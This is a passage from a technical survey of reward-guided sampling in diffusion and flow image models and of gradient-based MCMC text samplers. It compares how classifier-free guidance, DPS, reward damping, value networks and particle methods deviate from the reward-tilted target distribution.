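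Ventura and colleagues argue that the crowded case describes text prompts, since a prompt can combine three to five of roughly a thousand concepts, giving up to 10¹⁵ combinations. But for M = 10¹⁵, ln M is only about 35, which is small relative to the thousands of numbers that encode an image, and their own theory predicts weak distortion when ln M is a small fraction of d. The crowded case could still be right, depending on what one counts as the dimension, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The continuous case avoids this problem, and prompts that differ by degrees seem closer to it.

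Ventura and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 prompts and 20 images for each. They found that as w increased, the average image moved away from the unguided average and variety fell. But they measure distortion against p(x|z), and p* is itself narrower than p(x|z) where classes overlap. In Bradley and Nakkiran's example at w = 2, the stochastic sampler reduces the variance from 1 to 0.39. The variance of p* is 0.50, so the sampler's departure from p* accounts only for the drop from 0.50 to 0.39. For Stable Diffusion, the variance of p* is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the lost variety comes from p* and how much from the sampler.

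### Why users may prefer the distorted samples

Guidance became standard because it makes images look better. For the image model DiT-XL/2, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 at w = 0.5. FID measures the difference between the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. If the network had sampled p(x|z) correctly without guidance, guidance could hardly have brought its images so much closer to real ones. So the unguided sampler must have substantial errors, and mild guidance seems to offset some of them.

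Bradley and Nakkiran separate two possible benefits of guidance. With perfect scores, it might produce a distribution that people like more than the real data, for instance because many training pictures from the web are cluttered and guidance favours a clearly visible subject. It might also reduce the damage done by imperfect scores. They illustrate the second benefit with a small network that had learned the score accurately only near the largest cluster of the data. Unguided samples often ended up in improbable places, while guidance concentrated the samples around the large cluster, where the network was accurate. They think both effects probably occur. Pavasovic and colleagues accept that their theory, which assumes perfect scores, cannot explain guidance's success in practice, and they suspect that score errors are the reason.

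Guidance also doesn't improve every image. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) finds that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(z|x) over the samples but makes some samples fit their label less well. Images that hardly match the label dominate that average, so lowering it mostly means producing fewer of them. This helps a user who wants one good picture of a fox, and who may not notice that the foxes have become more alike, but using the samples to estimate how often something occurs under p* would give the wrong answer.

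## What does reward-gradient guidance sample instead?

With a general reward, the gradient a sampler adds at each step is only an estimate of ∇ log h. Later steps can cancel or add to the error at one step, so that error alone does not determine the distribution of the finished outputs. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the whole process for a Gaussian base model with a quadratic reward, which gives the guided distribution in closed form.

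They study flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that carry each sample from noise to output along a learned velocity field b. Time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished output), and xₜ = (1 − t) · noise + t · output. The guided flow is

dx/dt = b(x, t) + ((1 − t)/t) ∇ log h(x).

With the exact h, the finished outputs follow p*. In practice, the sampler replaces h with the plug-in estimate, an average over k sampled completions.

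The randomness in each estimate matters less as the steps get smaller. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove, under regularity conditions, that the path converges to the one produced by the average estimate. The bias remains, and each k has its own limiting distribution.

### One Gaussian, solved exactly

Let the base model be N(μ, σ²) and the reward −(x − a)². The results depend on λ and σ² only through s = λσ², the steering strength relative to the width of the base distribution. Under p*, the mean moves a fraction 2s/(1 + 2s) of the way from μ to the peak a, and the variance is σ²/(1 + 2s). Guidance with k = 1 gives

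fraction moved = √(πs) · e^(−s) · erfi(√s)

variance = σ² e^(−2s)

where erfi(y) is 2/√π times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to y.

| s | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, guided | Variance / σ², exact | Variance / σ², guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.187 | 0.833 | 0.819 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.500 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 1.076 | 0.333 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.889 | 1.205 | 0.111 | 0.0003 |

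For weak steering, the guided and target distributions nearly agree. Once s passes about 0.85, the guided mean goes beyond the peak of the reward, which the target mean never does. The overshoot is largest near s = 2.3, at about 28%, and then slowly disappears. The guided variance keeps shrinking exponentially, while the target's shrinks only like 1/(2s).

In the earlier example with μ = 0, σ² = 1, a = 3 and λ = 1, the target's mean is 2, but guidance produces outputs centred on 3.23. Their average reward is −0.19, higher than the target's −1.33. However, their distribution is 2.4 nats from p*, so it scores 2.4 lower than the target on the objective that defines p*, reward minus the KL penalty. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking. Researchers had previously attributed it to the complexity of neural reward models or the way developers train diffusion models, but a one-dimensional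 Gaussian and a parabolic reward are enough to produce it.

The guided distribution is a correct tilt for a different reward, not for the requested reward at another strength. In the example, the user asked for strength 1 and a peak at 3, but guidance produced what exact steering would produce at strength 3.19 toward a peak at 3.73. No choice of λ makes this sampler exact, because under an exact tilt with the requested reward, the fraction moved and the variance ratio always add up to 1, as the table's exact columns show. The guided values add up to more than 1 at every s > 0.

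### Why guidance pushes too hard

In this Gaussian case, guidance with k = 1 agrees on average with DPS, which takes the gradient of λ r at the denoised prediction x̂. A completion is x̂ plus Gaussian noise whose size doesn't depend on x. The gradient of a quadratic reward is linear in the completion, so the noise averages out and leaves exactly the gradient at x̂. The closed form above therefore also describes DPS in the same flow. The two methods can differ if the spread of the completions varies with x or the reward isn't quadratic.

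The exact term equals this gradient divided by 1 + 2λv, where v is the variance of the possible completions. At the start of generation v = σ², so guidance pushes 1 + 2s times too hard, or 3 times at s = 1 and 9 times at s = 4. The ratio falls to 1 as the output takes shape. The exact push is smaller because the exponential in h already gives most of the weight to completions near the peak, so moving x makes less difference. (Reward damping, which Dandapanthula and Boffi propose as a correction, divides λ by this factor.)

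Overly strong guidance explains the narrow distribution, but the overshoot also depends on the sampler being deterministic. The denoised prediction lies closer to μ than the point where the unguided flow would carry x. Guidance keeps pushing x until the prediction reaches a, and by then the flow would carry x past a.

Adding fresh noise at every step removes the overshoot. Solving the same Gaussian case for the stochastic sampler gives a fraction moved of 1 − e^(−2s) and a variance of σ²(1 − e^(−4s))/(4s). At s = 1 these are 0.865 and 0.245σ², so the mean still moves too far and the outputs are still too narrow. However, the variance no longer shrinks exponentially as s grows. At large s it approaches half the target's variance, similar to the stochastic version of classifier-free guidance in Bradley and Nakkiran's example.

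Huang and colleagues' flow map reward guidance also avoids the overshoot, by scoring the point where the deterministic flow would end. Dandapanthula and Boffi find that the mean then moves a fraction 1 − e^(−πλσ), which never exceeds 1. But the variance becomes σ²e^(−2πλσ), which is 0.2% of the base variance at λ = σ = 1. For base distributions with σ below π, this method contracts the outputs more than the plug-in flow does at the same λ.

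### What more completions can do

The plug-in estimate becomes exact as k goes to infinity, but a moderate k may not remove most of the bias. Dandapanthula and Boffi bound its effect on the output, still for a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward. If the k-completion flow and the one-completion flow start from the same noise, their outputs differ by at most a constant times √(log k), whatever that noise is. The constant depends on λ and the shape of the base distribution, but not on the dimension.

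The square root comes from a bound on the expected maximum of k Gaussian samples. The k-completion estimate weights the completions by their exponential rewards, and a weighted average cannot exceed the largest of the k draws. The largest of k standard normal draws is on average at most √(2 ln k), which is 2.0 for k = 8 and only 3.7 for k = 1,000.

The first step of the example shows the effect. At t = 0 the completions are draws from the base model N(0, 1), and the push is proportional to the gap between the peak a = 3 and the weighted average completion. With the exact h, the weighted average is 2 and the gap is 1. With k = 1, the weighted average is a single draw with mean 0, so the gap is 3 on average. The largest of eight draws averages 1.42, so with k = 8 the gap is at least 1.58 on average.

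If the peak is at a = 9 instead, the exact weighted average is 6. Reaching it requires √(2 ln k) ≥ 6, or at least 66 million completions, because the draws have to include outputs that the base model almost never produces.

Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that removing reward hacking within a mode takes exponentially many completions. This is right for distant peaks and for the far tails of the distribution in general. Because the bound holds for every starting noise, the tails for any finite k shrink as fast as they do for k = 1, so they stay too thin. But few samples lie in the far tails. The theorem limits how far extra completions can move the outputs, and it gives no rate at which the bulk of the distribution approaches the target. For a nearby peak and modest s, it doesn't rule out a few dozen completions being enough.

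Dandapanthula and Boffi report that raising k did not help in a two-dimensional test with s = 1.5. They judged this from plots of 200 samples and did not measure a distance.

### Other noise schedules and rewards

The formulas also assume that the random process that generates the completions uses a noise schedule called memoryless, which makes the finished output independent of the starting noise. The guided flow can reach p* only if the two are independent. The noise in this schedule grows without limit as t approaches 0, so practitioners usually choose a schedule with less noise.

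The overshoot in the table depends on the schedule. A milder schedule introduces a bias in the opposite direction, even with the exact h. Suppose the squared correlation between the starting noise and the unguided output is 0.5, and s = 1. The target then has a fraction moved of 0.667 and a variance of 0.333σ². Dandapanthula and Boffi's general formulas give 0.50 and 0.375σ² with the exact h, and 0.45 and 0.37σ² with the one-completion estimate. In both cases, guidance moves the mean too little and leaves the outputs slightly too wide. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that the exact h misses the target under every schedule that leaves some correlation between the starting noise and the unguided output.

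For rewards that aren't quadratic, the evidence comes from experiments. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried a reward with two peaks, for which h has no closed form, so they approximated h using 1,000 completions drawn from the exact distribution. Guidance with k = 1 again clustered the samples too tightly around the peaks. The same happened with mixtures of two Gaussians when they varied the components' shapes, weights and positions.

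Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, derive an exact formula for the bias of DPS that covers general base models and smooth rewards, for the stochastic sampler with a perfect score. The formula gives the ratio between p* and the distribution DPS samples as an average over random noising paths, so one can in principle compute which outputs DPS produces too often.

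For a reward of the form −(α/2)(Ax − y)², where y is a measurement and A a linear operation on the image, they simplify the formula further. DPS then behaves approximately as if α were α + 2α²K(x), where K(x) is never negative and measures how strongly the denoised prediction responds to changes in x. This amounts to treating the measurement as more precise than it is. The simplification correctly predicts that the variance falls below the target's, but the size of the effect is only rough. In the Gaussian example at s = 1, it predicts a variance of 0.14, while the stochastic sampler's true value is 0.25 and the target's is 0.33.

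Implementations of DPS deviate further because they usually divide the gradient by the size of the remaining mismatch with the measurement, which turns a squared-error reward into an unsquared one with a hand-tuned weight. Porteous and colleagues show that the push then no longer fades as the sample approaches the measurement, so the sample jumps back and forth across it. They observed this when steering a model of handwritten digits toward the digit 3. A common remedy is to stop guidance before sampling ends, but they prove that this produces yet another reweighting of the base model.

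### Choosing between modes

A base model with several modes raises a separate problem because p* also determines each mode's probability. In a Gaussian mixture, exact guidance is a weighted sum over the modes, and each weight includes that mode's value of h. A high-reward mode can therefore attract distant samples. The plug-in estimate, however, uses only the rewards of the completions it draws, most of which end in the nearest mode.

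Dandapanthula and Boffi prove the failure in a deliberately simple case. The base model has two equal Gaussian modes at μ and −μ, and every negative output incurs a penalty R. The probability of a non-negative output is then:

- under the target, 1/(1 + e^(−λR));
- under plug-in guidance with any finite k, 1/2;
- under best-of-n over guided runs, 1 − 2^(−n).

Guidance leaves the flow unchanged here because the reward is a step function. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the step, so every completion contributes a gradient of zero. Best-of-n fails to find a non-negative output only if all n runs are negative, which has probability 2^(−n).

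Best-of-n matches the target only when λR = ln(2ⁿ − 1), because its formula contains neither λ nor R. For n = 4 that is λR ≈ 2.7, where both put 0.9375 of the probability on the good side. At λR = 1 the target puts 0.73 there, so best-of-4 selects too strongly. At λR = 5 the target puts 0.993 there, so best-of-4 selects too weakly. A user who changes the steering strength therefore has to change n as well to keep matching the target.

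In simulations with modes at 5 and −5 and λR = 5, single guided runs ended on the good side 50.2% of the time. Best-of-4 raised this to 93.1% and best-of-8 to 99.6%. These rates match the formula, and the 99.3% target lies between its values for n = 7 and n = 8.

The proof depends on the missing gradient and would still hold if the modes were close together, which limits its implications for smooth rewards. When Dandapanthula and Boffi replaced the step with a smooth bump centred at 3, guidance did shift samples toward the positive mode.

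Methods that don't differentiate the reward can also respond to a step in it. Takakura and colleagues tested two such methods on a distribution with modes at −3 and 3, with a reward of 10 for positive outputs. Estimating ∇ log h from finitely many completions sometimes failed to select the mode at 3. Their own method, which follows the gradient of the expected reward, selected that mode but did not sample the target distribution.

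With a smooth reward, guidance can also put far too many samples in one mode. Porteous and colleagues give an example with two modes, one centred about 3.4 above a line and the other about 4.9 below it, where the reward favours points near the line. The base model gives the farther mode enough extra probability that the target splits about 50/50, but DPS put about 99% of its samples in the nearer mode. Within each mode, the samples also lay too close to the line. Guidance can therefore move samples between modes, but it does not control how many, and it can move too many or too few.

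Independent tests also found that DPS does not sample the correct distribution. In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) replaced the base distribution with a large set of samples from it, which let them compute the correct steered distribution at every noise level. They then ran DPS with exact scores. Depending on the hand-tuned weight, its samples were too spread out or too concentrated partway through generation. Some finished samples lay in modes of the base model that contradicted the measurement, and others fitted the measurement but were improbable under the base model. These errors occurred even when the measurements were linear and only one mode was correct, as long as the base model had several modes.

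### The checkerboard test

The most informative experiment by Dandapanthula and Boffi uses a small network trained on points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward is a smooth bump that peaks at 1 at the point (0.5, 0.5), and λ = 10. They can draw exact samples from p* by rejection sampling, which picks a random point in the filled squares and accepts it with probability exp(10(r − 1)). They drew 5,000 samples per method. In the table, total variance is the sum of the variances in the two directions, and the best-of-n samples are chosen from guided runs with k = 1.

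| Method | Total variance | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact samples from p* | 0.457 ± 0.021 | 0.914 ± 0.003 |
| Guidance, k = 1 | 1.930 ± 0.048 | 0.764 ± 0.004 |
| Guidance, k = 8 | 1.397 ± 0.068 | 0.804 ± 0.007 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.520 ± 0.026 | 0.914 ± 0.003 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.107 ± 0.010 | 0.978 ± 0.002 |
| Best-of-4 with reward damping | 0.429 ± 0.022 | 0.920 ± 0.004 |

Guidance under-optimises here, the opposite of its error on the single Gaussian. Its outputs have too little reward and about four times the target's variance, because too many samples remain in squares far from the bump. Using eight completions helps a little.

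Best-of-2 happens to match the target's mean reward, but its variance is too high by more than the stated uncertainty. Best-of-4 goes well past the target, with less than a quarter of the correct variance. Damping brings best-of-4 close to the target in both mean reward and variance, though this doesn't establish that the distributions are the same. The network's training errors also affect the comparison, since the exact samples come from the true checkerboard.

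### What the FLUX.1 images can tell us

Dandapanthula and Boffi also steered FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using four kinds of reward. Nobody can sample p* for such a model, so they had no known target to compare the outputs with. They compared outputs with exact samples or densities only in the Gaussian, mixture and checkerboard tests.

The blueness reward is the average blue value minus the average red and green values. Guidance turned whole pictures blue. A painting of an artist by candlelight lost the artist or the candles, and a fox lost its orange fur.

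The masked-brightness reward is the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere. Guidance with this reward removed the welder described in the prompt.

**ImageReward** is a neural network trained to predict human preferences. Under its guidance, an archaeologist who was supposed to be brushing talismans was shown without a brush, and a picture meant to show a miner's life above and below ground became a single dramatic scene.

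For one prompt, the reward was the log-odds that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B would answer "yes" when asked whether the image clearly showed a neon sign with the word "ECLIPSE".

The first three experiments are recognisable cases of reward hacking, but they don't show whether the sampler or the target is at fault. At λ = 50 or 100, p* itself might consist of blue pictures without a visible artist. The generation procedure also differs from the flow in the theorems. It rescales the gradient to unit length, so λ is no longer the multiplier in the exponent of p*. It applies guidance at only 5 of the 28 steps and draws completions with a fast approximate method. Each setting in these three experiments has only four images.

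The yes/no reward gives firmer evidence. Over 20 images, the average probability of a "yes" was 0.781 ± 0.074 without guidance and 0.626 ± 0.104 with it (± two standard errors). An exact tilt can never lower the average reward or the average of any quantity that rises with the reward, such as this probability. So we can conclude, without knowing p*, that guidance probably did not sample it here at any positive strength. The gap is somewhat larger than the combined uncertainty, but it comes from a single prompt.

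With k = 8 the average was 0.776, about the same as without guidance. The improvement over k = 1 could come from the extra completions or from the weaker steering, because the k = 8 run used λ = 50 and the k = 1 run used λ = 100. Choosing the best of 16 images brought every version to between 0.90 and 0.91, including the unguided one.

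## Can a better gradient remove the bias?

On a Gaussian with the reward −(x − a)², plug-in guidance with k = 1 pushes 1 + 2λv times too hard, where v is the variance of the completions, so one repair is to divide by this factor. It comes from averaging the exponential reward. If the completions of an unfinished output x have mean m(x), then

log h = −λ(m − a)²/(1 + 2λv) + constant.

The average plug-in push is the gradient of the numerator alone. Dandapanthula and Boffi correct for this with reward damping, which replaces λ by a strength that changes during generation:

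λₜ = λ/(1 + 2λvₜ), where vₜ = σ²(1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t²σ²)

Here vₜ is the variance of the completions at time t. It falls from σ² at the start to 0 at the end, so for λσ² = 1 the strength rises from λ/3 to λ. With this strength schedule, one completion per step is enough to sample p* exactly in the limit of small steps. The proof assumes a Gaussian base model with the same variance in every direction, this quadratic reward, and the memoryless noise schedule.

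A smaller constant λ doesn't have the same effect, because it weakens guidance by the same factor at all times, while the excess is largest at the start and zero by the end. At λσ² = 1, multiplying λ by 0.55 gives the correct variance, but the mean moves 0.77 of the way to the peak instead of 0.67. Multiplying λ by 0.44 gives the correct mean, but the variance is 0.41σ² instead of 0.33σ².

If the base model's variance differs between directions, each direction needs its own factor. The 2 in the formula comes from the curvature of −(x − a)², so other rewards need other corrections. With Gaussian data and a linear reward, the plug-in push is already right on average, and damping would make it too weak. If the reward curves upward, as x² does, the plug-in push is too weak even without damping.

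For real models σ is unknown, and Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune. In plots of samples from Gaussian mixtures, damping came closer to the target than k = 8. Damping also helped with their other mixtures, but only partly corrected the clustering when the reward had two peaks.

On FLUX.1 they report that damping reduced reward hacking at least as well as k = 8, with an eighth of the computation per guidance step. A whole image took 11–23 seconds with k = 1 and 37–76 seconds with k = 8. But the damped runs used λ = 100, while the k = 8 runs used λ = 50. With σ = 0.1, their usual setting, the damped strength is 33 at the start and 37 at t = 0.8. Unless the guided steps came very late, guidance in the damped runs was nearly constant and about 30% weaker than in the k = 8 runs. We therefore can't tell from the images how much of the benefit came from the schedule and how much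 from weaker steering.

Damping also can't help with choosing between modes when the reward is a step function, since it only rescales a gradient that is zero.

### Cheaper and better completions

Another approach is to draw enough completions to estimate h accurately. Simulating a random path for each completion is slow, and differentiating through the path is difficult. Dandapanthula and Boffi use GLASS flows, a method by Holderrieth and colleagues that replaces the random path with a deterministic one starting from fresh noise.

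GLASS flows need no extra training. At each point on the inner path, the sampler has two noisy views of the same finished output: xₜ and the current inner state. Because the noise is Gaussian, a weighted sum of the two views keeps all of their information about the finished output and has the same form as a single, cleaner view. The base model's denoiser can process that view directly. For example, two views at t = 0.5 combine into one at t ≈ 0.59. With an exact denoiser and the memoryless schedule, the completions have the correct distribution. However, each completion still takes a lot of compute, with 50 inner steps in the checkerboard test.

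Diamond maps and Meta Flow Maps shorten the inner path by training a network to jump along it. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes xₜ, the time and fresh noise, and returns a finished output in one step, with different noise giving a different completion. An ordinary flow map returns only one output for each xₜ, so it can't represent the spread of completions that h depends on.

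Potaptchik and colleagues use these completions in two ways. If the reward has a gradient, they differentiate the plug-in estimate of log h through the network. Their other estimator doesn't need a reward gradient. On the straight path from noise to data, the unguided flow moves x with velocity

(average completion − x)/(1 − t).

The exact guided flow has the same form, but the average weights each completion by its exponential reward. The estimator computes this weighted average from k completions. (For a linear reward, the exact weighted average is available without sampling, by shifting the denoiser's input.)

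Both estimators converge to the exact push as k grows, but at finite k they can err in opposite directions. In the earlier Gaussian example with its peak at 3, the plug-in push at the first step was too strong, averaging three times the correct push with one completion and at least 1.58 times with eight. The gradient-free push is proportional to the weighted average, not to its gap from the peak, so it is too weak, averaging zero with one completion and at most 0.71 times the correct push with eight. A large disagreement between the two would therefore suggest that k is too small.

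Consistency also requires the completions to have the correct distribution. If the one-step network has learned it imperfectly, more completions give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Consistency also does not determine how large k must be.

Implementations often give up consistency for numerical stability. Dandapanthula and Boffi rescale the gradient to unit length in their FLUX.1 experiments and describe this as standard. Even with the exact h, rescaling would keep the direction of ∇ log h but discard its length, which reflects how much the expected outcome changes as x moves. Where all the completions score about the same, the exact push is close to zero, but the rescaled push is as strong as anywhere else. A sampler that rescales this way won't converge to p* however many completions it draws.

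### Steering each output separately

Huang and colleagues drop p* as the goal of flow map reward guidance. For each starting noise, they look for the push u that maximises

r(finished output) − ∫ |u|²/(2λ) dt.

Their guidance term is λ times the gradient of the reward at the point where the unguided flow would end. They prove that this term solves this problem up to an error of order λ² when λ is small. It is also the best push for any λ if steering lasts only an instant.

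Neither result concerns p*, and the Gaussian case with a quadratic reward shows how different the goals are. Guidance moves each output the same fraction f of the way from where it would have landed to the reward's peak a. This multiplies the distances between outputs by 1 − f and their variance by (1 − f)². Under p*, the same shift in the mean shrinks the variance less, by a factor of 1 − f. The two variances agree only if guidance does nothing (f = 0) or puts every output at the peak (f = 1).

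Solving the control problem perfectly doesn't remove the bias. At λ = σ = 1, the perfect solution has a variance of 0.058σ², compared with 0.333σ² under p* and 0.002σ² with the practical guidance term. Huang and colleagues suggest stopping guidance early to restore variety, and they prove that some stopping time gives the same variance as the perfect solution. In their Gaussian example, stopping at t = 0.3 gives a variance comparable to that of p*. But stopping early doesn't change the relation between the mean and the variance. If the stopping time is chosen to match p*'s variance of 0.333σ², the mean moves 0.42 of the way to the peak, compared with 0.67 under p*.

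In this Gaussian case, the method samples exactly from a different target. Under the squared Wasserstein penalty that Moitra and colleagues study, the best procedure also moves every output a fixed fraction of the way to the peak. So flow map guidance may be suitable for improving individual outputs, but not for sampling with the probabilities under p*.

### Networks that predict the reward

A value network removes the need to draw completions during generation, but whether it can be exact depends on what it is trained to predict. If we train a network with squared error to predict exp(λr) from a noised output, the best possible network returns h. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* instead uses a network that predicts the expected reward, and justifies this by showing that the expected reward agrees with the soft value to leading order in the scale of the reward.

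The approximation quickly worsens as λ grows. Suppose the reward takes only two values, which differ by R, and an unfinished output has some chance of ending with the higher one. The table gives the push from a network that predicts expected reward perfectly, as a multiple of the exact push.

| λR | 1% chance | 50% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 1.08 | 1.57 |
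| 5 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 4.98 |

At λR = 5, the network barely pushes outputs that are heading for the low reward, and pushes the others much too hard. The expected reward changes smoothly with x even when the reward itself jumps, so this is still better than the plug-in method, which gets no gradient from such a reward.

For a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward, the network's push equals the average plug-in push with k = 1. Even a perfectly trained network would therefore overshoot and produce narrow outputs, as the plug-in flow does.

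*VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) traces a further error in real networks to their training data. The gradient of the expected reward is proportional to the covariance between the finished output and its reward, taken over the possible completions. DPS replaces the reward with a linear approximation at the denoised prediction, so it misses the effect of the reward's curvature. The stitched network uses the real reward but learns from noised dataset images with an empty prompt, whereas the generator follows a particular prompt. This mismatch hardly matters at low noise, where xₜ nearly determines the finished image, but at high noise the network's prediction is close to the average reward of the dataset.

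Kim's method takes one deterministic step to a less noisy state, evaluates the value network there, and uses the chain rule to carry the gradient back to the current state. Without the step, the method is ordinary value guidance, which is exact if the value network is exact. If the step goes to zero noise, the method becomes DPS, which is exact for a linear reward and a perfect denoiser. Kim stops at 60% of the current noise level to balance the network's error against the error in DPS's approximation. In a two-dimensional mixture with a known value function and a deliberately mismatched network, the method came closer to the target than DPS or ordinary value guidance.

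"Exact" here refers to the expected reward. Kim defines the soft value but approximates it with an estimate of the expected reward, so the errors in the table remain. Kim also rescales the gradient in the image experiments to match the length of the stitched network's gradient, and tunes the strength separately for each reward.

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) fine-tune an image generator by reinforcement learning, together with a value network, or critic, that predicts the expected final reward from a noisy image. They then reuse the critic during generation by adding its gradient. This works for rewards that have no gradient, such as whether the requested text is legible in the picture.

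However, the critic predicts the rewards of the fine-tuned generator, not of the base model p, so even a perfect critic would not estimate log h. If fine-tuning had already produced p*, further steering toward the reward would move the output distribution away from p*. Liang and colleagues present the method as a way to raise quality, which doesn't require sampling p*.

### Runs that push on each other

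Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*, generate many outputs together, and the push on each one depends on where the others are. They first choose a path of distributions from noise to p*:

pₜ(x) ∝ qₜ(x) exp(ρ(x, t))

Here qₜ is the base model's distribution at time t, and ρ rises from 0 at the start to λr at the end. For images, ρ is tλ times the reward at the denoised prediction. DPS uses the same prediction, but in this method it affects only the intermediate distributions. The path still ends at p*, so the method doesn't need h.

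Outputs that simply follow the base flow would not stay on this path. At each x, the probability needs to grow or shrink at a relative rate g(x) − E[g], where g is the rate at which ρ changes along the flow. Sequential Monte Carlo makes this correction by weighting the particles, then copying some and dropping others. Interacting particle guidance adds a velocity u that moves probability to where it is needed:

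∇·(pₜu) = −pₜ(g − E[g])

If u solves this equation exactly and the base flow is exact, particles that start from the right noise distribution are distributed as pₜ at every time t and end as samples from p*, without needing weights. The derivation does not require a Gaussian base model or a quadratic reward, so in principle u corrects how much probability each mode gets as well as the shape of each mode.

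In practice the equation is too hard to solve, so Kalaivanan and colleagues build u from smooth functions centred on the N particles and find the best regularised fit by solving a system of N linear equations. They ignore the slightly unequal weights that the remaining error would give the particles. The exactness result doesn't cover this approximation, whose accuracy depends on N and on the choice of functions.

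The method was tested on Gaussian mixtures in 256 dimensions, for which the correct answer could be computed. With 256 particles, its error in the mean was 0.84, compared with 2.2 and 3.7 for the best versions of two sequential Monte Carlo methods. The comparison did not include independent guided runs, so we can't tell from it how much the interaction improves on ordinary guidance.

Interacting particle guidance still has difficulty moving particles between modes. To change the proportion of arctic foxes, sequential Monte Carlo can copy arctic foxes and drop some red ones. Interacting particle guidance has to turn one kind into the other, which is easy only while there is enough noise for the two to overlap. Kalaivanan and colleagues warn that particles may fail to cross between modes when the reward's gradient is much weaker than the base score. They suggest choosing a different path, or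 regularising the fit more strongly and bringing back the weights and resampling.

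## Do gradient-based text samplers reach their target distribution?

Most of the methods so far need an estimate of h because they steer an output before it is finished. A text sampler can avoid this by writing a complete draft and then repeatedly revising it. For a complete text x, the base model and the reward are enough to compute p(x) exp(λ r(x)), which gives the target probability up to the normalizing constant Z. A Markov chain, a process in which each draft depends only on the one before, can sample from a distribution without using Z.

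Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, set out the two conditions under which a chain over finitely many texts settles on p*. First, after enough steps the chain must have some chance of being at any text, wherever it started. Second, p* must be invariant: if the drafts already have the distribution p*, a revision leaves that distribution unchanged. The usual way to ensure invariance is the Metropolis–Hastings test. If q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing the revision x′ from the draft x, the test accepts the revision with probability

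min{1, p*(x′) q(x|x′) / [p*(x) q(x′|x)]}

and otherwise keeps x. Z cancels in the ratio.

The test works with almost any proposal, but a bad one makes the chain useless. If the proposal swaps in random words, the test rejects nearly everything. Researchers therefore turned to gradients, and in particular to Langevin dynamics, the method behind the corrector step in classifier-free guidance. Let U(x) = −log p(x) − λ r(x), which this literature calls the energy. Each step is

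x ← x − (α/2) ∇U(x) + √α · ξ

where α is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The guarantee that many small steps lead to exp(−U)/Z applies only to smooth densities on a continuous space.

Text is discrete, so a sampler can't change a word by a small amount. But a language model first turns each word into a vector, its embedding, and the rest of the network is a differentiable function of those vectors, so U has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. The gradient describes how U would change if an embedding moved slightly. The moved vector would not correspond to any word, so the sampler then needs a way to get back to real words.

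### COLD, MuCoLa and Structured Voronoi Sampling

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck et al., 2022) replaces each word with a list of scores, one for every entry in the vocabulary. The language model receives an average of the word embeddings, weighted according to these scores. Langevin dynamics then adjusts the scores to lower an energy that combines fluency with constraints such as required keywords. To recover a text, COLD works from left to right and, at each position, picks the highest-scoring word among the language model's k most likely next words.

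The convergence result that Qin and colleagues cite concerns a density over all these soft sequences. Du and colleagues point out that this density may be almost unrelated to the target over texts. The target depends only on the values of U at real words, but the density also depends on its values between them. Suppose U is equally low at two words, but stays low over a region ten times as large around one of them. The sampler will end up near that word about ten times as often, although the target gives both words the same probability. Choosing the highest score at the end, instead of sampling, changes the distribution again.

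The space between words also causes practical problems. In *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022) found that most low-energy solutions in that space were garbled text. Their method, MuCoLa, takes a Langevin step on the embeddings and then replaces each vector with the embedding of the nearest word. This makes every draft a real text, but the replacement breaks invariance. The chain uses only the gradients of U at the words, and gradients at isolated points don't determine how much U differs between them.

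MuCoLa also reduces the noise toward zero as it runs. Kumar and colleagues write that the process then converges to a sample from the target. This would be wrong even in a continuous space, because Langevin dynamics with its noise variance multiplied by T samples from exp(−U/T). As T goes to zero, that distribution concentrates on the points where the energy U is lowest, so the process becomes optimisation.

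*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) came closer to sampling the target distribution. It divides the embedding space into Voronoi cells, each containing the points nearer to one word than to any other, and spreads each word's probability over its cell as a truncated Gaussian. A continuous sampler that visits each cell with the right probability samples words from the right distribution.

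The sampler uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the sample as a particle with momentum. Langevin dynamics is the version that makes a single short move each time it draws a momentum. The potential energy U jumps at the boundary between two cells. If the particle has enough momentum, it crosses the boundary and slows down or speeds up to conserve total energy. Otherwise it bounces back.

The density inside a cell is the word's probability divided by the cell's Gaussian volume, so the method needs that volume. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, and Du and colleagues found that approximate algorithms barely worked beyond 100 dimensions. GPT-2's embeddings have on the order of 1,000. Amini and colleagues assume that all cells have equal volume, and acknowledge that this might not hold. If one word's cell has three times the volume of another's, the method produces the first word three times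 too often relative to the second.

### A language with two words

Du and colleagues tested these methods on a language small enough to solve. It has two words, −1 and +1, and every text is five words arranged in a ring, so there are only 32 texts. The energy is −0.42 times the sum of the products of neighbouring words, so texts whose neighbouring words match are more likely.

They computed MuCoLa's limiting distribution exactly from its matrix of transition probabilities. It was fairly close to the target at some step sizes but not correct at any. The table shows the results of solving the same chain for very small steps, α = 1.5 (the value they chose for their sampling runs), and very large steps.

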